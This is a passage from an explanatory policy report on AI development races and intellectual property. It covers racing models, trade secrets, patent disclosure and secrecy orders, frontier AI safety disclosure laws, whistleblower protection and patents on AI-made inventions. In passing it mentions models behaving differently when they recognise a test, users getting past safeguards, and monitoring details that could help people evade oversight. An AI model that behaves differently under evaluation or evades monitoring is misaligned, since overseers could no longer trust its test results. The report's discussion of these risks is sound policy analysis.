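and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. When e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When μ is small, a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by taking risks.

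Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing to an equally careful rival by s × e, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because a team's own lack of safety matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

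s = μ / (e × n)

or, if this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful and weak teams take risks. Since the most capable team always wins, the risk is high only when all the teams are weak.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the important quantity is the gap Δ between the best two teams. The second team could win by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then succeed with a probability of almost s − Δ, whereas accepting defeat is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays only if s × e is larger than Δ. The leader can therefore keep its rival from trying by choosing

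s = Δ / e

or complete safety if the gap is at least e.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for some example values:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
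| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Teams are safest when they don't know their position, because they can't tell when taking a risk would help them most. Learning about rivals usually increases the danger, because the leader finds out when another team is close behind. But with two teams and a capability range of 0.5, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues note that this can happen when enmity and the range of capability are both low.

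Trade secret law could affect both Δ and e. Secrecy may widen the gap between the leader and the second team (Δ), which lets the leader be more careful. But if secrecy also makes winning more exclusive, losing becomes worse and e rises. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If stronger secrecy raised Δ to 0.3 and e to 0.75, the level would still be 0.4. A longer lead makes the leader safer only if e rises by a smaller proportion than Δ.

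### Which assumptions decide the matter

If sharing methods made all developers equally capable, Δ would be zero in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader would take no precautions, and disaster would be certain. In Gan's model, complete publication also makes developers equal, but it produces the slowest and safest race. The models disagree because they give developers different ways to compete.

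In Gan's model, developers always spend 5% of their computing power on safety and every discovery reaches all of them, so none can get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't change their capability, but they can improve their score by cutting safety. Real developers can both improve their capability and cut safety. If Gan's developers could arrive earlier by skipping tests, they would keep racing even after everyone had published everything they knew about training.

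The effect of openness also depends on the number of competitors, which Gan keeps fixed when findings become public but Bostrom expects to grow. Suppose partial publication lets followers catch up sooner, which lowers Gan's contest sensitivity, but also lets a fourth developer reach the frontier. The contest sensitivity would have to fall by about a quarter to keep the racing hurdle where it was with three developers. A little more openness could therefore make the race worse even if complete openness would make it better.

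Differences in computing power complicate both arguments. Gan assumes that every developer has the same amount. If one developer has much more than the others, publishing methods will not make them equal, and they will compete for chips instead. But that developer would also keep some of the room to pause that Bostrom wants it to have.

One way to deal with foreign rivals is to publish methods but monitor every data centre large enough to use them. This is part of a proposed international agreement called Plan A. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, fears that Anthropic's figures undermine this approach. If a frontier model needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations, smaller data centres that nobody monitors may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic was describing most of its models from 2026, so its most capable ones may have used more. Either way, every published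 improvement lowers the amount of computing that inspectors would have to look for.

Complete and immediate publication seems unlikely while frontier developers hesitate to reveal even how much computing they use. Knowledge instead spreads partially and unevenly, through departing staff, distillation and selective releases. This resembles the situation that worries Bostrom more than the one in Gan's proposition, because followers get closer to the leader but still have plenty to compete for. Weaker trade secret protection alone would probably have the same effect.

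Developers could also tell each other how fast they are moving without revealing their methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

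In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of information could be dangerous because a leader can use it to learn when a rival is close. But the teams in the model choose a level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh point out that such a static model can't represent developers who watch each other and respond. In their own model, stopping first is safer when news of a stop spreads quickly. Reports on pace are more likely to help if they come often enough to show a slowdown and if developers have agreed in advance how to respond. A single report that two developers are nearly level could make both hurry.

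## What patent filings and safety laws reveal or keep hidden

Developers choose most of what they publish, but the law requires some disclosures. Patent applicants must explain their inventions, and recent laws in California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to report on the dangers of their models. Outsiders need information about a system to check it, but some of that information could also help people build weapons or get around a model's safeguards.

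### What a patent application teaches

Patent applicants must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and for AI this can include details of the training data. The European Patent Office updated its guidelines on this in 2024. According to the legal news service JD Supra, an application now discloses too little if it doesn't describe the mathematical methods and training data in enough detail to reproduce the claimed effect. In the guidelines, the office compares such an application to "an invitation to a research programme".

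The company with the new data order would therefore have to explain how it sorts its text, and perhaps what the text contains. This would help a rival's engineers but would be of little use to a safety evaluator, who wants to know whether the finished model helps people make dangerous pathogens, whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how easily users can get past its safeguards. A patent application doesn't have to cover any of this, or even identify which of the company's models use the method.

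Patent applications also become public late, usually 18 months after filing. The entire takeoff period in Gan's baseline lasts 18 months, so an application filed at the start would not become public until the end.

In the United States, an applicant can avoid this publication. *Requests for Nonpublication*, from the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), explains that the company must ask when it files and certify that it has not sought and will not seek a patent on the invention anywhere that publishes applications after 18 months. A company that hasn't decided whether to file abroad can't certify this. An application with a nonpublication request normally stays confidential unless the office grants the patent, so a company that fails to get one can still rely on secrecy. In exchange, the applicant gives up patent protection in most other countries.

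Companies can also patent one part of a system and keep the rest secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests patenting the parts that people would find hard to exploit. For example, a developer might disclose how it trained a filter against dangerous requests, but not which requests still get through. This would limit misuse, but the developer would decide what to hide and might do so for commercial reasons.

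*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents the patent system as evidence that disclosure and commercial protection can coexist, and recommends drug companies as an example for AI. Drug companies publish how they run clinical trials and what remains uncertain, while patents protect their products. But they can reveal this much because rivals can't legally copy a patented drug. An AI developer that relies on secrecy doesn't have that protection if it reveals too much.

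Patents are more useful for seeing where a technology is heading. *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* (2024) recommends them as a public source of information about surveillance algorithms, but warns that a worrying patent does not prove that its owner uses the invention questionably. The paper also describes a proposal for patent offices to notify human rights agencies about troubling neurotechnology inventions, and suggests that AI regulators could receive similar notices. A notice might prompt a regulator to ask which models use an invention, but the regulator would need other powers to get an answer.

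### When the government keeps an application secret

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American officials can issue a secrecy order, which keeps a patent application unpublished and ungranted to protect national security.

USPTO staff screen every application on arrival for subject matter that might affect national security, according to the examiners' manual in *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (USPTO, 2023). They use a list of sensitive technologies, but the current version is secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a 1971 version that includes chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

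The USPTO sends sensitive applications to the relevant agencies. *Patent Security Reviews*, from the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), describes how DTSA passes them to the armed services and defence agencies, then returns a joint recommendation. The Department of Energy and other agencies chosen by the president can also review them. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner for patents has to issue a secrecy order.

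While the order is in force, the USPTO continues to examine the application but will not publish it or grant a patent. The inventor and anyone else who knows about the invention may face fines or prison for disclosing it. The exact restrictions depend on the type of order. The mildest type mainly prevents illegal exports and lets the owner apply for patents in certain allied countries. Another requires the owner to treat the invention like other classified material. A general order forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes this rule.

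An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it for up to a year at a time for as long as it considers secrecy necessary. The owner can petition to have the order lifted, but the USPTO forwards petitions to the appropriate defence agency for a decision and estimates it will receive only about five a year (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025). If the petition fails, the owner has sixty days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Owners can also claim compensation, but Nestor quotes a 1980 congressional report that called this right "more illusory than real".

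Calvin and Leung reported 5,792 secrecy orders in force in 2018. The latest official figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020. The Navy and Air Force requested almost 80% of the new orders, and none of them applied to private inventors. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors.

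Secrecy orders are rare. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) says that about 50 of the 600,000 applications received each year are placed under one. That figure is too low for 2024, but even 356 orders would be only about one for every 1,700 applications.

Nobody outside the government can tell how many of these orders concern AI, because the official figures count orders by agency and type, not by technology. The law doesn't exclude AI, and an application for a military AI system could well lead to an order. There is no public record of an order against a frontier developer, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a developer under an order could not describe the invention.

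Secrecy orders apply only to inventions that someone tries to patent, which leaves a large gap in their ability to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. A developer that keeps its training methods secret never submits them for review. An inventor may also have already published the invention during the grace period before filing. Nestor argues that an American reform that took effect in 2013 widened this exception, making secrecy orders less effective.

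Secrecy orders can also keep information from outside evaluators. Under a general order, a developer would need permission before showing them the invention and would lose the benefit of a patent for as long as the order lasted. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether anyone had patented an invention released from secrecy in 2018, the USPTO had no record of it. Developers who expect an order therefore have another reason not to file.

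### What developers must report

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require similar safety disclosures. Both apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the important duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

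| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Same as California | Summary of training data, and sometimes summaries of safety documents |
| For the authority only | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Same as California | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
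| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Trade secrets | Developer may redact public documents | Same as California | Public summaries may omit them, and officials must protect them |

A safety framework describes how a developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response and how it protects the model's weights from theft. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Readers can learn what a developer concluded, but the summary may not contain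 enough detail for them to repeat the tests.

Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before releasing them. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires them to send the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Both states exempt these summaries and incident reports from public records requests. Each state will publish only a yearly report on incidents, which won't identify the developers, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

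The two acts also give different weight to secrecy. Californian officials must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets before they pass an incident report to another part of government, while New York's officials may consider it but don't have to. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds that New York's office can make rules requiring further reports or publications.

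Both states let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and must keep the full version for five years.

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a paradox that makes trade secret claims over software hard to challenge. Nobody can tell whether code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but disclosing it could destroy the secret. Most companies therefore assert that their code is secret, even if it may not qualify. A reader of a redacted safety report would have the same problem, because they couldn't tell whether the developer had blacked out a valuable training method or an embarrassing test result.

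A developer that abused this right would take some legal risk, since both acts prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York, which is small for companies with revenue above $500 million.

The acts also miss some important cases. If Anthropic counts operations the same way the acts do, it would not have to publish reports on the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan put below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether the definition should change. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, but a thief might keep the weights for months before causing any harm.

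The EU's code treats theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives developers five days to report it. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter also give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out trade secrets. The AI Office can therefore learn much more than its American counterparts, but the public may learn less about safety. Europeans do get a summary of the training data, which neither American act requires.

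The American acts may also face challenges in court. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Next Web (2026). In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt expects the department to argue that laws such as SB 53 compel speech. Nestor thinks secrecy orders may be unconstitutional for the opposite reason, because they forbid speech in advance.

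### Protection for employees and outside researchers

A developer's own employees may be the only people who know that a redaction hides a danger. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting dangers, or to use contracts to silence them. This protection covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. An engineer who works only on making training faster would probably not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law would still protect them for reporting a violation.

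Federal trade secret law protects people who report a suspected violation of the law to officials in confidence. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers that may be legal. They can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or independent researchers, so a report can prompt an investigation without the public learning of it.

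Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and must update them monthly on any investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. EU law protects people who report violations of the AI Act.

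Researchers outside the company have less protection. To find out whether a model will help with an attack, they may have to make requests that the developer's terms of service forbid. The developer could then close their accounts or threaten to sue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to allow testing by people they have not invited.

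The EU's code offers more. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service and giving the developer time to respond before publishing. They also promise to give some evaluators free access to versions of a model with few safeguards. But developers select the evaluators, so the code does little for critics they turn away.

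*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports coordinated disclosure, which is common in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately so that the company can fix it before the public hears about it. This addresses much of the worry about misuse, but few researchers will report a flaw if they expect to be sued.

### Who should see what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those used only inside companies. It says that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure, but that low transparency makes independent research harder. A developer that tests its own models and chooses which results to publish has a conflict of interest, particularly if a bad result would delay a release.

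Developers have good reason to withhold some information, because rivals and criminals can learn from it. Rivals can learn even from information that shows only what a model can do. A list of prompts that made a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus would help anyone who wanted to grow one, and a detailed account of a monitoring system would help people avoid it.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares these objections with older arguments about computer security. Companies in that field also warned that openness would harm innovation, but transparency grew and does not appear to have crippled the industry. The California report also argues that secrecy will not keep AI secure. But a software company can often fix a flaw soon after learning of it, while an AI developer may need months to make a model resist a new kind of attack and cannot recall weights that people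 have already downloaded. The experience with software is therefore a better argument for publishing how often a safeguard fails than for publishing exactly how to defeat it.

Tiered access, in which different people see different amounts of information, is an obvious compromise. Suppose the company with the new data order finds that its model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus unless a filter blocks the answer. It could tell the public that the model has this ability, how often the filter failed in tests and who ran them. A few approved evaluators could see the prompts and test the model without the filter. The regulator could see everything the evaluators saw, plus any results the company had redacted.

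Rivals would not learn the data order from any of this. Sharing a trade secret with someone who must keep it confidential does not normally end its legal protection, so the commercial objection to private disclosure is much weaker than the objection to publication. Evaluators would sometimes need such secrets. For example, they can't trust a good score on a safety test without knowing whether the training data contained the test questions. Tiered access would let them look at the data, although each additional person with access could leak it.

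The public would still have to trust the regulator, because outsiders could not tell whether a regulator that said nothing had found no problems or lacked the staff to look for them. The summaries that reach California's Office of Emergency Services may be too brief to reveal a problem. The California report also discusses concerns about "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information without changing their behavior. It argues that public disclosure makes accountability more likely because journalists, researchers and civil society groups, as well as governments, can then act on the information.

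A regulator could get around the trade secret paradox if it had the power to compare the full document with the published one in private and order the company to restore anything it had no good reason to hide. SB 53 makes developers keep the full versions for five years but does not expressly give the Office of Emergency Services this power. New York's office might be able to create a similar check through its rulemaking power.

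## Who may own what AI systems invent, and how this changes the reward for being first

An advanced AI system could produce drugs, materials or chip designs that its developer might then patent, and several writers have worried that this raises the stakes of the AI race. *Robot inventors are on the rise* (Chae, 2018), an article on a World Economic Forum white paper, asks whether patents on AI-made inventions could give too much power to the few companies that own the systems. Naudé and Dimitri cite the white paper for the warning that, because an AGI will be able to innovate, the company that builds the first one will have a huge advantage if it can patent what the AGI invents. They recommend amending patent law to make AGI races less risky, but they don't specify the amendment.

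The argument relies on patents lasting longer than a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and its system makes a thousand useful inventions in that time. Patents would let it keep a rival from using them for up to twenty years after filing, whereas it would otherwise lose most of this advantage once the rival's system could make the same inventions.

In Gan's model, the effect of patents on the race depends on who receives the income from them. The baseline prize is worth 3B, where B is the value of each developer's business. If patents add B to the prize alone, the hurdle for a month's delay rises from 8.3% to 9.3%. If the three developers share the extra B equally, because each can patent its own system's inventions, the hurdle falls to 7.2%. Patents on AI-made inventions would therefore intensify the race only if the developer of the first system obtained most of the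 valuable ones before the other systems arrived.

### The rule that an inventor must be human

Most of the law on this question comes from test cases brought by Stephen Thaler, who built an AI system called DABUS. One of its neural networks generates ideas and another evaluates them. In 2019 Thaler filed an international patent application for a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming DABUS as the only inventor.

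According to Zhang's *AI Inventor Coming To Canada?* (2026), the European Patent Office refused Thaler's application, as did the patent offices of the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China, New Zealand and Canada. Britain's Supreme Court upheld the British refusal in December 2023. An Australian judge sided with Thaler in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. Thaler appealed the Canadian refusal in December 2025. Global Law Experts reports that India's patent office also refused the application in April 2026. South Africa granted the patent in 2021, but its patent office did not examine the application, according to WIPO. In September 2026, *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, still described a human inventor as a requirement in the United States, the EU and India.

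These cases decided who can be an inventor, not who can own a patent. American law doesn't let a company be an inventor either, so companies usually get their patents from employees, whose contracts transfer the rights. An AI developer can do the same if one of its employees counts as the inventor of what the system produced.

USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) replaced stricter guidance from 2024 and made it easier to argue that a person who used AI is the inventor. The US patent office now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses one is the inventor if they conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough.

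Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a cheaper way to train models, and it suggests the new data order. The engineer, who started with only a goal, now has a complete idea that came from the system. The guidance does not settle whether this counts as conception. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*, suggests that recognising a valuable output and pursuing it, or writing an insightful prompt, may now be enough. Balsters's *AI-assisted inventions* explains that a Swiss court took a similar view in June 2025, rejecting DABUS as an inventor but accepting that a person who contributed to the AI process could be one.

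### Why naming a human may leave the reward intact

Patent examiners rarely have a reason to ask how much the human contributed. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Applicants have to explain how an invention works but not how they arrived at it, so WIPO warns that an AI system's role can stay hidden. Chae describes two American patents from before DABUS on inventions that came from AI systems, one of which was an earlier system of Thaler's. Both named only humans as inventors, and nobody told the patent office about the AI.

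Thaler later tried to name himself as the inventor in Britain, but the patent office refused, Pinsent Masons reports. He had already said that DABUS was the inventor. A company that named an employee from the start would have avoided this problem, because British law does not require applicants to identify AI-generated inventions (Bosse, 2025, *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that some organisations will exaggerate their employees' contributions to get patents on discoveries made largely by machines.

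Naming an employee as the inventor of something an AI system invented would be risky. In many countries, a patent can be revoked for naming the wrong inventor, according to WIPO's *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI*. A company accused of infringement could demand the owner's prompts and the system's logs, which might show that the employee did little more than press a button. The owner would then lose the patent while trying to enforce it.

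In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that investors should account for this uncertainty when valuing AI-assisted inventions. A buyer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a court will revoke a patent for this reason should pay about a fifth less for it. The discount could be larger for inventions by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* gives the example of an agent that works through ten million molecular combinations, a process the conception test was never designed for.

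A clearer threshold for human involvement could reduce the discount. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) proposes filing test applications with different levels of involvement, so that examiners have to decide which are sufficient. Companies would then know how much human work to arrange and record. For now, the human-inventor rule probably makes patents on AI-made inventions less valuable but still worth owning.

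### What a leading developer could actually collect

Some of the most impressive results from AI systems can't earn patent income. OpenAI can't patent its Navier–Stokes proof, for example. It could try to patent a machine that used the result in a new way, but once the proof was public, anyone else could try to do the same.

Patentable inventions often need years of further work. WIPO points out that AI may make the inventive step cheap without removing the cost of research and product development. A drug discovered during a six-month lead still has to go through clinical trials and might not earn anything for a decade. The AI developer would have to run the trials itself or share the income with a drug company.

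The developer could instead sell access to the system and let its customers make the inventions. The human-inventor rule then puts the developer at a disadvantage, because patent rights belong first to the customer's employee and normally pass to the customer. The developer gets a share only if its contract provides for one, though it can still charge more for access.

Suppose a drug company expects a new molecule to be worth $100 million with a patent and must spend $60 million testing it. The company would pay up to $40 million for an AI system's help in finding it. If copying would reduce the molecule's value to $50 million without a patent, the company would not develop it and would pay nothing for the system's help. Patents thus increase the demand for AI systems. But if a rival's system could find a molecule worth $90 million, the leading developer could charge only $10 million more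 than the rival. Much of the benefit of patents would go to customers and to all developers with capable systems, so patents would add less to the winner's prize than the original argument suggests.

A developer far enough ahead might still keep its system private and file the patents itself. OpenAI and Anthropic apply for few AI patents, which suggests they are not preparing to do this on a large scale. Google applies for hundreds a year and would be in a better position to do it.

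### What happens when AI systems produce inventions in bulk

A leader that tried to patent thousands of AI-made inventions would have to show that each one was new and not obvious. Each published application becomes prior art, which makes later inventions harder to patent. The leader's early applications could therefore block its rivals' later ones and some of its own. A rival could also publish many AI-generated ideas to keep the leader from patenting them.

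AI systems may also produce the same inventions for different users. Shah (2026) notes in *AI and your invention* that generative AI tools often learn from overlapping sources and may give similar answers to similar prompts. If many engineers could get the data order by asking an ordinary chatbot, a patent office might well consider that order obvious.

Writing the patent applications is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said at a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred AI-drafted patents to human ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. WIPO reports concerns that AI-generated applications could overwhelm examiners, and that a dense web of patents could leave others little room to develop related technology. In that case, the leader might gain from filing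 the most applications, even if courts later rejected many of the resulting patents.

### How different rules would change the reward and disclosure

Lawmakers have several alternatives to the present arrangement. The table compares their likely effects.

| Rule for AI-made inventions | Reward for being first | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No patents, strictly enforced | Lower for products that rivals can copy, but similar for methods used in private | More secrecy about methods |
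| Full patents, with an AI inventor or a human or corporate sponsor | Higher, because patents would be more secure | More, including the AI's role |
| Shorter patents | Somewhat lower | Similar to today if applicants admit the AI's role |
| Higher bar for obviousness | Fewer patents, but perhaps a larger share for the leader | Less about inventions that fail the test |
| Separate right | Depends on its length and scope | Could include algorithms and training data |

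Refusing patents on AI-made inventions would let anyone use the ones that become public. Supporters argue that AI systems don't need incentives to invent. But the companies that pay for the systems do respond to incentives, and American Action Forum's *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law?* warns that AI-driven development could suffer if companies can't patent the results. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) says companies could either invest less because others can copy their inventions, or keep the inventions secret.

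The outcome depends on the invention. Chemists can analyse a drug once it is on sale, so secrecy would protect it poorly and, without a patent, the developer's reward would fall. Training methods used inside a data centre can stay secret, and frontier developers already keep most of them secret. Refusing patents on these methods would therefore do little to change the reward or what rivals learn. WIPO adds that AI may make products easier to reverse-engineer, which would make secrecy less effective and give companies more reason to want patents.

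**Full patents** could go to a "sponsor", who might be the person or company that trained, owned or operated the AI system. WIPO describes this as a way to be honest about the AI's role while still having someone responsible for the patent. The choice of sponsor is crucial for the race. If the law chose the operator, customers would usually own what they invented with the system. If it chose the company that trained the system, a leading developer could claim patents on its customers' inventions, which would come close to the reward that Naudé and Dimitri feared. Dividing each patent among everyone who contributed would avoid this, but could make the patents hard to manage and enforce.

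**Shortening patents** from twenty years to ten would cut the reward by less than half for an invention that earns income from the day of filing, because early income is worth more. If that income is steady and the owner discounts future money at 10% a year, ten years of protection is worth 73% as much as twenty. If the income also shrinks by 20% a year as technology moves on, ten years is worth 95% as much. But a drug that reached the market ten years after filing would get no protection from a ten-year patent. Shorter terms would therefore discourage slow, expensive projects more than the quick software improvements that matter most in a race between AI developers.

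*Artificial Creations* (2020) proposes reduced patents for artificial inventions, partly to preserve the reward for purely human ones. It considers the objection that companies might go back to relying on people to invent, but calls this absurd. Companies would more likely keep using AI and name a human inventor to get the longer patent term.

**A higher bar for obviousness** could give the leading AI developer a larger share of patents. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a proposal for examiners to ask what would be obvious to a skilled person with an ordinary AI tool. Many routine inventions would then fail, which should limit the flood of patents. But the leader's system would be better than an ordinary tool, so its inventions could pass while its followers' inventions failed. Examiners could avoid this by using the best existing system as the standard,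 but they could not know what an unreleased system could do.

**A separate right** for inventions made by AI would let lawmakers choose the length of protection and demand more disclosure than patents do. WIPO suggests that this disclosure could cover algorithms, training data and the methods behind the AI system. A developer would have to reveal something about its most valuable technology to protect one of its system's inventions, so it might instead keep the invention secret or seek an ordinary patent in an employee's name. To prevent such patents, lawmakers would have to make all patent applicants disclose how they used AI, and give patent offices a way to check.

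## National competition as a reason to change patent and copyright law

Politicians often describe AI as a race between countries, chiefly the United States and China, and people who want to change intellectual property law have adopted the same language. Some want stronger patents, so that investors put more money into American research. AI developers want to train models on copyrighted books and articles without needing permission. Both groups warn that China will benefit if the law stays as it is.

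### The case for stronger patents

Andrei Iancu, a former director of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, made this argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026. In *Testimony of Andrei Iancu* (2026), he says that a new technology can take decades to reach the market, while investors must commit their money at the start. They therefore want to know in advance whether a court will uphold the patent. He argues that *Alice* and three other Supreme Court decisions since 2010 have made this impossible to predict, and that research, funding and eventually whole industries will move to countries with clearer rules.

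In a letter to the committee, the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP, 2026), which Iancu co-chairs, similarly claimed that unreliable protection drives researchers, companies and investors towards work where they can more predictably recover their costs. *Former Trump official*, a commentary reposted by JBizNews, applies this claim to AI and calls the global AI race "also an IP race".

Iancu thinks start-ups suffer most, because a patent may be their main asset, while large companies can rely on their size, secrets and legal budgets. Some evidence supports this. A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) cites a survey of 475 venture capital and private equity investors in which 62% said they would be less likely to invest without patent protection. Iancu also cites a study of thousands of firms, which found that after *Alice*, large firms' sales and profits grew,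 while small firms lost value and used about a third more non-disclosure agreements. If the same held for AI, stronger patents would lead small developers to disclose more.

China has moved the other way. According to *Testimony of Mark A. Cohen* (2025), Chinese law has more written exclusions than American law, but examiners have applied them more leniently to software and AI since 2019. They consider a claim as a whole and ask whether it uses technical means to solve a technical problem and achieve a technical effect. The company with the new data order could answer that its method cuts computing by a fifth, which sounds like a technical effect. It would not have to argue over whether the method is an abstract idea.

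Iancu adds that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies tracked by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The institute ranks countries mainly by their highly cited research papers, so its ranking is evidence that Chinese science is strong, but it doesn't show that patent law is the reason.

### The bills before Congress

The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA) would replace the court-created exceptions to patent eligibility with its own list. The list excludes mathematical formulas on their own, mental processes, unmodified human genes and natural materials, and processes that are substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural or artistic. According to Iancu, a process that people can't practically perform without a machine would be eligible. Inventions would still have to be new, not obvious and properly described.

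The data order would almost certainly pass, since nobody can train a large language model by hand. Recentive's methods for scheduling events and television programmes would be harder to classify, because they are business processes that may also need a machine. J. John Lee of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, warned the committee that undefined terms like these could lead to new lawsuits rather than certainty.

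Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons introduced the current version of the bill in May 2025. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing that October, and the full Judiciary Committee held its first in July 2026. A&O Shearman reports that the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, said members were still "studying and trying to understand" the bill and had not reached a consensus. *PERA* (Crane, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal on 19 November. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and Tillis did not run for re-election.

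IPO's *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026) also lists the PREVAIL Act, which would make it harder to challenge patents at the Patent Office. Stewart, a former acting director of the office, argues in *IP at a Crossroads* (2026) that such challenges often burden the owners of strong patents. After the November midterm elections, Stewart said that Congress now had a chance to settle the rules on patent eligibility, challenges and remedies.

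Supporters and opponents of the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA) both say they speak for small companies. EFF's *Strong Opposition to the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA)* (2026) is a letter from organisations that represent start-ups and independent software developers. A start-up with a good patent could gain from PERA, while one that receives a demand from a patent troll could lose a cheap way to defend itself.

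### Where the money has gone

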